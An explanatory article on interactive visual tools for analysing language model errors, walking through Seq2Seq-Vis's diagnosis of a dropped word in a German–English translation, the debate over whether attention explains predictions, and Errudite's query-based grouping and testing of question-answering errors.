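# Visual tools for inspecting language model errors, and how far they reach into multi-step reasoning

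## Inspecting errors by case, by group and by reasoning step

Error analysis is the study of when, how and why a model fails. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a common way to analyze their errors is to read a sample of wrong answers and label each with a likely cause. Researchers have also built interactive software for this work. For example, Seq2Seq-Vis (2018) is for translation models, Errudite (2019) was tested mainly on systems that answer questions about a passage, and the Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT (2020), is for language models more generally. All three are visual analytics tools, which combine computation with linked, interactive displays so that a person can explore data and test hypotheses.

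At first, these tools dealt mostly with short outputs, such as a label, a phrase or a translated sentence. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, sometimes more than a hundred sentences, and one faulty sentence early on can make much of what follows wrong. Somebody therefore has to find the faulty sentence, as well as learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. In medicine or law, recognising the fault takes training that most software developers do not have.

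### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The basic unit of error analysis is the instance: one input with the model's output and, where there is one, the correct answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, and accuracy is the share of them that a model gets right. A subgroup, or slice, consists of all instances that meet a stated condition, whether the model got them right or wrong. "Questions longer than 20 tokens" defines a subgroup. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word.)

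Here is an invented benchmark of 150 questions in three subgroups.

| Subgroup | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | 50 | 48 | 31 |
| Unit conversion | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Questions containing "not" | 50 | 32 | 49 |
| All | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |

The bottom row shows the same 80% score for both models, but improving date arithmetic could add at most two correct answers for Model A and 19 for Model B.

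Real models differ in the same way. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The totals for OpenBuddy and Smaug, both versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, differed by seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction with three objects. Another pair differed by four correct answers on a single task, 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One model did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. More training on wordplay would be a poor way to fix that difference. Both pairs are selected examples, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

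Earlier work also found large gaps between leading models. In 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another across twelve benchmarks. For *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had a model write out a solution to each question and name the skill behind each step, then grouped the questions by skill. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. The researchers examined hundreds of groups, many with little more than 100 questions, so some large gaps will have arisen by chance. Their best evidence that the gaps are not all chance is a routing test, in which they sent each question to whichever model had been most accurate on other questions requiring the same skills. This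 raised overall accuracy by about 3%, which chance differences would not have done because they would not carry over to new questions.

An average score can also hide how consistently a model answers equivalent questions. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark questions in several equivalent ways and counted how many versions each model answered correctly. They found 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. In about half of these pairs, one model scored higher when one correct answer across five wordings was enough, and the other scored higher when all five answers had to be correct. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two small Llama models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, where one model led by 10.0 points when all five answers had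 to be correct and trailed by 9.3 when one was enough.

### Linked views

A developer can write a script to get from the bottom row of such a table to the rows above it, but each new question needs new code. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a developer who asks how accurate a model is on questions that involve people's names. The developer needs a second program to find the names, then code to select the instances and recompute the score.

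Linked views shorten this loop. They show the same data in several displays, such as a chart of question types, a chart of answer lengths and a list of instances, and a selection in one display filters or highlights the others. Clicking "date arithmetic" in the question-type chart limits the length chart and the list to those questions. In Errudite, selecting a group updates every histogram to show the group's make-up and its share of errors.

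Linked views can speed up simple lookup. North and Shneiderman (2000), in *Snap-together visualization*, gave 18 people census data on 45 US states and nine kinds of question to answer. People worked 30–80% faster when they could click a state in a list to scroll to its detailed figures than when they had the figures alone. An unlinked list helped only when it held the answer itself, and people tended to ignore it when they needed the details. The study supports linked views as a quick way to find facts in a table, but it did not compare them with scripts or test whether they lead people to better conclusions about a model's errors. Clicking, unlike a script, leaves no exact record that another person can rerun, though some interactive tools save each selection as a written query.

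### Three levels of inspection

A person can look at a single case, at a group of cases or at the steps within a case.

Inspecting a single case shows what the model did with one input. It requires the input, the output and usually the correct answer. Tools that look inside the model also need its internal values, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide. A single case may also be a fluke. Faghih and colleagues compared the recorded result for each question with results on reworded versions. For the median model, the recorded result differed from the majority result across versions on 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and on 11.3% in MMLU. A developer who studies one of those failures may be explaining an error that depends on the question's exact wording, which can be checked with little effort by rewording the question and asking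 it again.

Inspecting errors by group can show where the model fails more often than it does elsewhere. This requires many instances with known answers, and a condition precise enough for software to apply to all of them. It also requires including the instances the model got right. In the table above, Model A answers 80% of unit conversion questions correctly, the same as its overall rate. But those questions account for 10 of its 30 errors, so someone who read only the errors might conclude that unit conversion is a weakness. Wu and colleagues note that published error analyses that sample only mistakes can lead researchers to prioritize groups that the model handles well.

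A high error rate in a group does not show what caused the errors. For example, questions containing "not" may also be longer or come from a harder source. One way to separate these explanations is to make a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to the input or the model's partial output, and see whether the result changes.

Inspection of the steps within a case requires a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, also known as its chain of thought. A step is one unit of that trace, usually a sentence, that a reader can judge right or wrong. A premise is an earlier step or given fact on which a later step depends. Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds and needs 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, twice a day, and a model writes this trace:

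1. 154 pounds is 77 kilograms.
2. One dose is therefore 154 milligrams.
3. The patient takes two doses a day.
4. The daily total is 308 milligrams.

The patient in fact weighs 70 kilograms and needs 280 milligrams. At this level, a person needs the trace, a judgement on each step and a record of which steps depend on which others to find where the reasoning went wrong and what followed from it.

Data on individual reasoning steps are harder to get than a list of right and wrong answers. Real traces are long. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 of them into 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 made a claim that someone could check. The full text is also often unavailable. In a survey of seven providers as of March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google showed only summaries of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral released the raw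 text. They listed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as releasing raw reasoning to programmers, but Anthropic's developer documentation describes the text as a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. A summary may leave out the faulty sentence that a person is looking for.

### Five tests of reasoning-level debugging

Reasoning-level debugging means finding which step is wrong, why it is wrong, what depends on it and where the same fault recurs. A tool that fully supports this kind of debugging lets a person do five things.

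1. Locate the first wrong step. In the dosing example this is the conversion to 77 kilograms. The second step contains a false number too, but its multiplication is correct.
2. Say why the step is wrong. The model divided by 2, and a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.
3. Trace what depends on it. The single dose and the daily total both rest on the false weight. The number of doses a day does not.
4. Find the same fault in other cases. If the model halves pounds elsewhere, the developer has found a habit and can write training examples or a check against it.
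5. Check that the step affected the answer. Someone can change 77 to 70 and let the model continue from there. If the total becomes 280, the conversion mattered. If the model still answers 308, the written conversion may have had little to do with the answer.

In Chen and colleagues' study of ReasonDiag, a system that checks and displays a single reasoning trace, participants had to locate and explain errors. Tracing what depends on an error comes from ReasonDiag's design requirements and was not a separate task in the study. The search for recurring faults follows a design requirement of VeriLLMed, a system that compares medical reasoning with a database of medical facts. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) drew up that requirement after talking to five developers, some of whom could find individual errors but could not tell one-off mistakes from patterns.

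Neither paper lists the fifth test among its requirements. It belongs with the others because a trace is text the model produced, and a step in it can be clearly wrong without having influenced the result. Correcting that step would improve the trace without improving the answer.

### Who inspects errors, and what they know

The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) sorts the users of such tools into model developers, model users and non-experts, overlapping groups ranked from most to least knowledgeable about deep learning. This ranking works well enough when the difficulty lies in the model, but it would put many physicians near the bottom, even though a physician is the person most likely to notice that a diagnosis rests on the wrong symptom. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) suits reasoning errors better because it describes people by the kinds of knowledge they have and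 the context that knowledge belongs to.

On that view, model developers know how to change a model but often cannot judge its claims. Two of the developers whom Xiang and colleagues interviewed said they often had to look up medical references or ask a specialist to decide whether an inference was plausible. Domain experts can judge the claims but may not know what to change in the model or its training. Tool builders have seldom brought the two groups together. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visual tools for machine learning, found that only five papers (9.6%) had both machine learning experts and domain experts among their study participants.

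A third group only wants to know whether to trust an answer. They may know little about the model or the subject, and a reasoning trace helps them less than one might hope. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and each of the five conditions had 25 people. People who saw the full trace accepted 76% of the correct answers, against 61% for people who saw the answer alone. For wrong answers the rates were about 55% and 53%, a negligible difference in a study this small. So the trace helped people recognise correct answers but didn't help them reject wrong ones. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted fewer of the wrong ones, about 47%. The paper concludes that traces make people accept answers regardless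 of whether they are correct, which seems a stronger claim than its figures support.

Readers are also much better at spotting some faults than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in short chains of reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people to each judge whether one chain contained a mistake. People noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, and they reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Their trust in the system closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict. The low figure for omissions matters for the first of the five tests, because a missing step leaves no sentence to mark as wrong, and readers can at most point to where the step should have been.

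## Tracing one wrong output through a translation model (Seq2Seq-Vis)

An omission is easier to notice in a translation than in a chain of reasoning, because the source sentence shows what is missing. *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) works through one such case. A German sentence about long journeys ends "wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "when it gets dark in the streets". The model's translation ended "when it gets to the streets", leaving out *dunkel* ("dark").

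Seq2Seq-Vis helps a developer find which part of the model lost the word. It works with sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or an article into a summary.

### Five stages from source to translation

Strobelt and colleagues divide the work of such a model into five stages.

1. Encode. A network turns each source word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and the words around it.
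2. Decode. Another network does the same for the target words produced so far. Its latest vector represents the unfinished translation.
3. Attend. The model compares the latest decoder vector with every source vector and computes how heavily to draw on each.
4. Predict. From the decoder vector and the weighted source vectors, the model computes a probability for every word that could come next.
5. Search. The model builds several partial translations side by side and returns the complete one with the highest score.

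Attention is the set of weights from the third stage, one for each source word. To compare two vectors, the model multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. It then converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. For source vectors x₁ to x_S and decoder vector y_t, the weight on source word s is:

a(s,t) = exp(x_s · y_t) / [exp(x₁ · y_t) + … + exp(x_S · y_t)]

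In a three-word sentence with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The weighted average of the source vectors then goes to the prediction stage.

The search stage exists because the most probable next word can lead to a worse sentence. At each step, beam search extends each of its K partial translations with every possible next word, scores each result by multiplying its word probabilities, and keeps the K highest-scoring results. In an invented example, "to" has a probability of 40% after "when it gets" and "dark" has 38%, but the best ending after "to" has a probability of 30% and the best ending after "dark" has 60%. The sentence with "dark" scores 23% and the sentence with "to" 12%, but the search can't find the higher-scoring sentence if it has already dropped "dark". This can happen even when K is well above 1, because the search keeps only K results in total,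 not K for each partial translation.

### What the tool displays

The upper half of the screen shows the translation process. Lines connect the source words to the target words, and a thicker line means a larger attention weight. The tool hides the weakest quarter of the lines for each target word to reduce clutter. A bar chart under each target word shows the most probable words for that position. A tree at the bottom shows the partial translations that the search kept.

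Encoder and decoder vectors are harder to display because a person can't read meaning off a long list of numbers. The lower half of the screen instead shows where similar vectors occurred in the training data. Strobelt and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 training sentences in advance and stored the resulting vectors. When the user selects a vector, the tool finds the 20 closest stored vectors and lists the sentences they came from, with the matching word in red. The user can move the red highlight one word along to see what came next in each sentence. LIT later reused this kind of nearest-neighbour lookup. Seq2Seq-Vis also plots each sentence's vectors as a path in two dimensions, so the user can see where two paths diverge or where one doubles back.

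The neighbours are only a rough guide to what the model learned. The larger of the paper's two German–English models was trained on 3.96 million examples, so 50,000 sentences are about 1.3% of its training data and may not include the most relevant one. A training sentence can also produce a similar vector without having caused the behaviour. Strobelt and colleagues therefore describe the training samples as a proxy for understanding a decision.

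### The search for the missing word

In the *dunkel* case, an analyst takes the five stages as five possible locations of the error and tries to eliminate them in turn.

The analyst begins with the encoder. Most of the 20 neighbours of *dunkel* were other uses of the same word or variations on it, and a few were odd, such as "db", so Strobelt and colleagues judge that the encoder worked. The neighbours rule out a gross failure, such as a vector that places *dunkel* among unrelated words. They are weak evidence against subtler faults, because the vector could be close to other uses of *dunkel* and still lack information that the later stages needed. There is also no rule for how many odd neighbours would count as an error.

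To check the decoder, the analyst looks at the vectors for "gets" and "streets", which lie close together and share neighbours. When the analyst moves the highlight one word along, the neighbours show "dark", "darker" and "darkness" as next words. The decoder was therefore in a state similar to those that preceded the right word in training sentences. This check is more informative than the encoder check because it concerns the missing word itself, but it still depends on a person's interpretation of a list. Strobelt and colleagues say only that the decoder does not seem a very likely cause.

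Strobelt and colleagues next reject an attention error "with high probability". The line between "gets" and *dunkel* was thick, so the model drew heavily on the right source word when it chose what to write after "gets". The attention weight is measured, so reading it doesn't require interpreting neighbours. But it can't have determined the output, because the model put a large weight on *dunkel* and still wrote "to".

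At the prediction stage, the analyst finds that the model wrongly gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". Strobelt and colleagues dismiss this mistake, arguing that the search should correct such near-ties. This is the weakest of the four eliminations, because it sets aside an error at the prediction stage rather than showing that there was none. The same team's short workshop paper, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (2018), groups wrong probabilities and failed searches together as decoding errors.

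The remaining possible cause is the search. No branch of the tree contained "dark", so the analyst concludes that the beam was too narrow and cut off the better sentence. To test this, the analyst clicks on "dark" in the bar chart, which forces the model to use the word at that position and continue from there. The model then produces the correct translation.

Forcing the word "dark" provides the best evidence in this case because the analyst changed something and observed the effect. The model could finish the sentence properly once "dark" was in place. This does not show that the search was at fault, because forcing a word overrides both the prediction and the search, and so would repair an error in either.

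The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives the standard definitions: a search error means that the decoder missed the highest-scoring translation, and a model error means that the model scored a worse translation higher. The analyst could tell them apart by comparing the total scores of the two complete sentences. If the sentence with "dark" scores higher, the search missed it. If it scores lower, a wider beam could have found it and still returned "to". Strobelt and colleagues state that "dark" leads to the more probable sentence overall, but they give no scores. They also write that a larger K would probably have brought "dark" into the search, but they didn't run this simple check.

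Even if the error were confirmed as a search error, widening the beam would not be a good general fix. For *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search that always finds a model's highest-scoring translation, and ran it on a full English–German test set. Beam search missed that translation for most sentences, even with K set to 100. For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. Search errors are therefore normal in such models, and many of them improve the translation. *Neural Machine Translation* also reports that an English–German model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, peaked at a beam width of 10 and then fell. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language in models that handle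 many languages. A developer who widened the beam to recover "dark" would need to check how the change affected every other sentence.

### Changing words, weights and prefixes

Forced-prefix decoding, the technique behind the click on "dark", fixes the beginning of the output and has the model generate the rest. Users can pick a word from the bar chart or type the start of a translation. Strobelt and colleagues also apply the technique to a model that shortens news sentences. For a sentence about Russia's defence minister calling for a joint front against terrorism, different forced words led to summaries of between five and thirteen words. Replacing "for" with "on" made the model add "on world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical. One early word can change much of what follows, and the same procedure can test whether a step in a reasoning trace matters.

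Users can also click on a source word to see words with similar vectors and swap one in, or type a new source sentence. They can overwrite the attention weights for one target word by clicking on the source words that should get more weight. In each case the tool shows the old and new results together.

These comparisons work well on a task with known rules. Strobelt and colleagues trained a model to rewrite dates in a standard format, one character at a time, and compared "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000". Both months begin with "Ma", so the model has to use a later letter to tell them apart. The attention for the month digit fell on "r" and "c" in "March" and on "y" in "May", and the two paths on the map separated at those letters. After "Ma" alone, the neighbours were split almost evenly between the two months. A reader can work out which letters ought to matter and see that the display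 highlights them, which is seldom possible for a sentence of ordinary German.

In another case, an under-trained English–German model wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The map shows the decoder vectors returning to nearly the same place after the first "in Stuttgart", roughly as one would expect of a loop. It doesn't show the cause, and a flat map can distort distances between vectors with many dimensions. Forcing a different word gets the model out of the loop in this sentence, but Strobelt and colleagues leave how to prevent such loops in general as an open research question.

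### Evidence that the tool helps people

Strobelt and colleagues refined the design in regular meetings with experts in machine learning and visualization, but did not run a user study. The experts tested prototypes and rejected some displays, including a chart of the changing vector values that they found too noisy. Two months after release, the project's website had more than 5,500 page views and 156 people had starred the code on GitHub. The most common request was for support for other software frameworks.

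Page views and stars measure interest in the tool. The case studies show what an analyst could do with it, but the people who built it chose the cases, and the analyst in them appears to be only an illustration. To test whether the tool leads people to correct diagnoses, researchers could plant known faults in different stages of a model and ask developers to find them, with and without the tool. Nobody has measured the method's accuracy, so the *dunkel* case is best read as a clear demonstration of how the method works.

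### Whether attention explains a prediction

The thick line between "gets" and *dunkel* can lead a reader to think that attention explains why the model wrote a word. A year after Seq2Seq-Vis came out, two papers disagreed over whether that reading is justified.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested models that classify texts, answer questions about a passage and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

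For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of the words with a ranking by gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each input word. Average agreement for their main models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A ranking based on deleting one word at a time gave similar results. For simpler models that process each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the main models do worse because each vector mixes in information from the whole text, so the weight on the vector for "waste" doesn't reflect that word alone.

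For the second condition, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classification by no more than 0.01. Such weights were easy to find. In one negative film review, the original attention focused on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where positive classifications depended on a few telling words and moving attention away from them changed the result.

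In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures but objected to their altered weights. The parts of a model that compute attention are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any working model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

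"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first replaced attention with equal weights. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so there is little point in asking what attention explains there. Another test trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. On the diabetes data, it already varied a lot for the negative cases, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

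Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining tests are more direct. They trained whole models to match the original's predictions using different attention. This worked, though the weights differed less than when they were chosen text by text. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, against 0.902 for the original. They then gave different sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's attention, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with attention from an adversarially trained model. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter. But adversarial weights did as well as the originals on one of the four datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against looking to attention for one true account of a prediction.

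So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one matches what the model computed. A developer looking for the cause of an error needs a faithful explanation.

Neither paper tested translation. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) did, using the same German–English dataset and software framework that Strobelt and colleagues used for the *dunkel* case. It tried three changes for each word of a translation: shuffling the attention weights, making them all equal, and removing the source word with the most attention. At least one change left the output word unchanged for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. The figure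 was 86% for "to" and 94% for the end-of-sentence marker, so an attention display is a poor guide to why a translation stopped too early. Equal weights don't single out a different source word, so calling them a contradictory explanation seems questionable. Removing the top source word is a fairer test, and it left 52% of function words and 15% of content words unchanged.

Given these results, the attention line is weak evidence of why the model wrote "to", since the model can often produce that word with its attention elsewhere. But attention seems to matter more for content words like "dark", so the weight on *dunkel* is still some evidence that the information was available. The analyst could have tested this in Seq2Seq-Vis by moving the weight off *dunkel* and seeing whether "dark" became less probable. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would apply to that test too, since the trained model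 would not have computed the new weights itself.

Later work has not settled the debate. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed it and found that the answer varies with the task and type of model. In one study in the survey, changing the weights seriously harmed translation but did much less harm when a model classified a single text. This is compatible with Moradi and colleagues' results, because a translation can get much worse overall while many of its function words stay the same. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why developers should use attention at all when salience methods are designed to score how much each part of the input affects the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention displays as a source of hypotheses that a researcher then tests by disabling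 parts of the model. That seems the right way to use the lines in Seq2Seq-Vis.

### What carries over to current models

Many current language models are decoder-only, meaning a single network processes the prompt and its own output as one continuous text. These models have no separate encoder to identify or rule out as the source of an error, but much of the tool's approach still applies.

| Part of Seq2Seq-Vis | In a decoder-only model | Access it needs |
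|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder vectors | One network produces the vectors for prompt and output | Internal values |
| Attention lines | Many sets of weights for each token | Internal values |
| Neighbour lookup | Works in principle | Internal values and training text |
| Next-word probabilities | Work as before | Token probabilities |
| Beam search tree | Applies only if the developer uses beam search | Control over how the model picks tokens |
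| Forced prefix | Works as before | An interface that accepts the start of an answer |

Attention is much harder to display in these models because they compute it several times in parallel, in units called heads, in every layer. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 sets of weights for each token. Methods that combine attention across layers agree better with the effects of deleting words than raw weights do, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

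The doubts about attention also apply to decoder-only models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to function words by 16–24% in small models of this kind. This had no effect on two of them, possibly harmed a third, and helped and hurt a fourth about equally. They confirmed the increase only over short distances and ran the two Llama models with two random seeds each, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a large attention weight is a poor measure of influence.

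Beam search is somewhat less important than it was. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that for open-ended text, developers now more often use sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability. A wrong word may then be due to chance, and the natural check is to generate the answer many times and count how often the word appears. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam search remains common for translation, even with large language models.

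Strobelt and colleagues wrote that tools like theirs need models with built-in ways to observe and modify internal values. Developers can do both with a model whose weights they can download, although neighbour lookup also needs the training text, which many companies don't release. Commercial interfaces generally return text but no internal values. Some also give probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens or accept the beginning of an answer, but neither feature is reliably available. Where a provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, an outsider has no original step to change and continue from, and so can't run the simplest and most convincing test in the *dunkel* case on that reasoning.

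## Defining groups of errors and testing their causes (Errudite)

The *dunkel* case explains one wrong translation, but a developer can't tell from it how often the model drops words for the same reason in other sentences. Errudite helps answer such questions by letting users define a group of instances with a written query, measure how often the model fails on that group, and edit every instance in it to test a suspected cause.

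Wu and colleagues designed Errudite after looking at how researchers usually analysed errors. In ten published papers, researchers had sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors. Samples this small give only rough estimates. If 10 of 50 sampled errors belong to a category, its true share of the errors could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

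Reading more errors would narrow that range, but the labels would still be too vague for other people to apply, and nobody would have tested the causes they name. Wu and colleagues therefore propose three principles:

1. Define each group precisely, so that another person would get the same group. "Questions longer than 20 tokens" is precise enough, and "long questions" is not.
2. Apply the definition to every instance in the dataset, including those the model got right.
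3. Test a suspected cause by changing the input and checking whether the error goes away.

### The query language

Most of the paper's examples concern BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a stretch of its text. BiDAF picked exactly the right words for 68% of the 10,570 questions in the validation set of the SQuAD benchmark. That leaves about 3,400 errors, of which a sample of 50 would cover about 1.5%.

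Errudite's queries combine targets, extractors and operators. Targets are the parts of an instance: the question `q`, the passage or context `c`, the correct answer `g` (for "ground truth") and the prediction `p(m)` of a model `m`. Extractors compute a property of a target. For example, `length(q)` counts the tokens in the question, and `overlap(q, sentence(g))` gives the share of the question's words that also occur in the sentence containing the correct answer. Operators compare and combine these values, so `length(q) > 20` defines the group of questions longer than 20 tokens.

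Users can also start from an example. If someone selects the name "John" in a wrong answer, Errudite suggests queries such as one for all predictions that start with a person's name. It ranks the suggested text patterns by this score:

usefulness = error rate in the group / |share of the dataset covered − 50%|

A pattern that covers 35.7% of the dataset and has an error rate of 27.1% scores 27.1 / 14.3, or 1.9. The formula gives higher scores to groups that are both large and difficult. But the score also grows without limit as coverage approaches 50%, even if the error rate is ordinary, so a high rank is only a reason to look at a group.

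### A query for distracting names

One SQuAD question asks who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage credits Murray Gold, but BiDAF answered "John Debney", who had arranged the theme in 1996. Four of the ten experts in the paper's user study independently explained such errors in much the same way. They thought BiDAF usually picks the right type of answer, such as a person for a "who" question, but other people in the passage distract it.

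Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a five-line query. The query uses entities, which are named things or quantities such as people, dates and percentages. The extractor `ENT` returns an entity's type, and `f1` measures the word overlap between the prediction and the correct answer, from 0 (no shared words) to 1.

| Line | Query | Condition it adds | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
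| None | | Any question | 68% |
| 1 | `ENT(g) != ""` | The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| 2–3 | `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more words of that entity type than the answer does | 79% |
| 4 | `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | BiDAF's answer has the right entity type | 88% |
| 5 | `f1(m) == 0` | BiDAF's answer shares no words with the correct one | 0% by definition |

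The full query returns 192 instances, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. In each one, BiDAF's answer is a wrong entity of the right type, so someone who read only these instances might well accept the distractor explanation. The rows above the last one also include correct answers, and they make distractors look much less harmful. Accuracy is 80% for all entity answers and 79% when the passage contains a potential distractor.

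That comparison is the most informative one in the table, but the 80% group includes the 79% group, which can hide a difference. If nine in ten entity questions had a potential distractor, the remaining tenth would need an accuracy of 89% to bring the total to 80%, and the real gap would be 10 points. Comparing questions with and without potential distractors would show the gap directly, and in Errudite this requires changing one condition. The query is also a little too broad because it counts a second mention of the correct answer as a potential distractor, so some of these passages may contain no competing entity.

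The rise to 88% is weak evidence about distractors. An exactly correct answer nearly always has the right type, so line 4 removes almost only errors, which necessarily raises accuracy. Together, the 79% and 88% figures imply that BiDAF picked an answer of the right type in about 90% of the cases with a potential distractor. This supports the experts' belief that the model is good at matching types.

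### Removing the distractor

To test whether distractors caused the 192 errors, Wu and colleagues used one rewrite rule to replace BiDAF's wrong answer in each passage with "#", then had BiDAF answer the question again.

| Result after the edit | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91 | 48% |
| A different wrong answer | 56 | 29% |
| The same place in the passage, now containing "#" | 45 | 23% |

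In the 91 corrected cases, BiDAF's mistake depended on the text that the rule removed, but this doesn't show that the entity's type caused the mistake. Removing BiDAF's original answer forces it to give another, which will often be correct whatever caused the mistake. Deleting wrong answers of a different type, and counting how many of those cases become correct, would test whether type matters. If the figure were also about 48%, sharing a type with the correct answer would not explain the errors. Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

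The 56 cases with a different wrong answer are weak evidence for the distractor explanation. The new answer was almost always another entity of the right type, which fits that explanation, but BiDAF gives answers of the right type about 90% of the time anyway, so the result would fit most other explanations too.

The 45 unchanged cases are the clearest evidence against the explanation. The symbol "#" has no entity type, so BiDAF probably selected that spot because of the surrounding words. These cases match the query but seem to have a different cause, which grouping alone could not have revealed.

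Wu and colleagues conclude that BiDAF handles distractors fairly well, but that distractors do confuse it when it makes a mistake. The first claim is better supported than the second. Either way, distractors would be a poor priority for a developer, because fixing all 192 errors would raise accuracy only from 68% to about 70%.

Rewrite rules also showed that the way BiDAF splits text into tokens caused fewer errors than it seemed to. BiDAF treated "1641-1679" as a single token, so it could not give "1679" alone as the year the chemist John Mayow died. A query for similar cases found 26 errors, and a rule that put spaces around the dashes changed 13 of them. Only 4 of the 13 became correct, so splitting the dates would have fixed less than a third of these errors. In 5 cases BiDAF still gave the whole range, and in 4 it gave a different wrong answer.

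Queries can also uncover faults in a benchmark. In a dataset where each question about an image has up to ten human answers, Wu and colleagues selected the questions with more than five different answers. These questions accounted for 29.9% of a model's errors. The researchers argue that such errors should probably not count as mistakes, because people couldn't agree on the answer.

### What ten experts did with Errudite

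Wu and colleagues ran 90-minute sessions with ten people who had each built between one and six question-answering models. The participants first tried to recreate error categories from the 2016 paper that introduced BiDAF, which were based on 50 hand-sorted errors.

One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model finds the right place in the passage but includes too many or too few words. Participants rated their confidence that they had captured it at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant accepted answers that were off by up to two tokens at either end, which gave 22.1%. Another required an F1 score above 0.7, which gave 13.8%. Both are reasonable readings of the published description. Errudite lets anyone rerun either query and get the same group, which makes the disagreement visible but doesn't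 settle which definition is right.

The participants were much less sure about "multi-sentence" errors, where the model would have had to combine information from several sentences, and rated their own versions of this group 2.8 out of 5. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a vague description in the original paper, which is probably part of the reason. But boundary errors are also easier to define, because they are visible in the text of the two answers. Whether a question requires several sentences depends on how a reader gets to the answer, and none of Errudite's extractors measures that. The low rating is an early sign that categories of reasoning are hard to express as queries on text.

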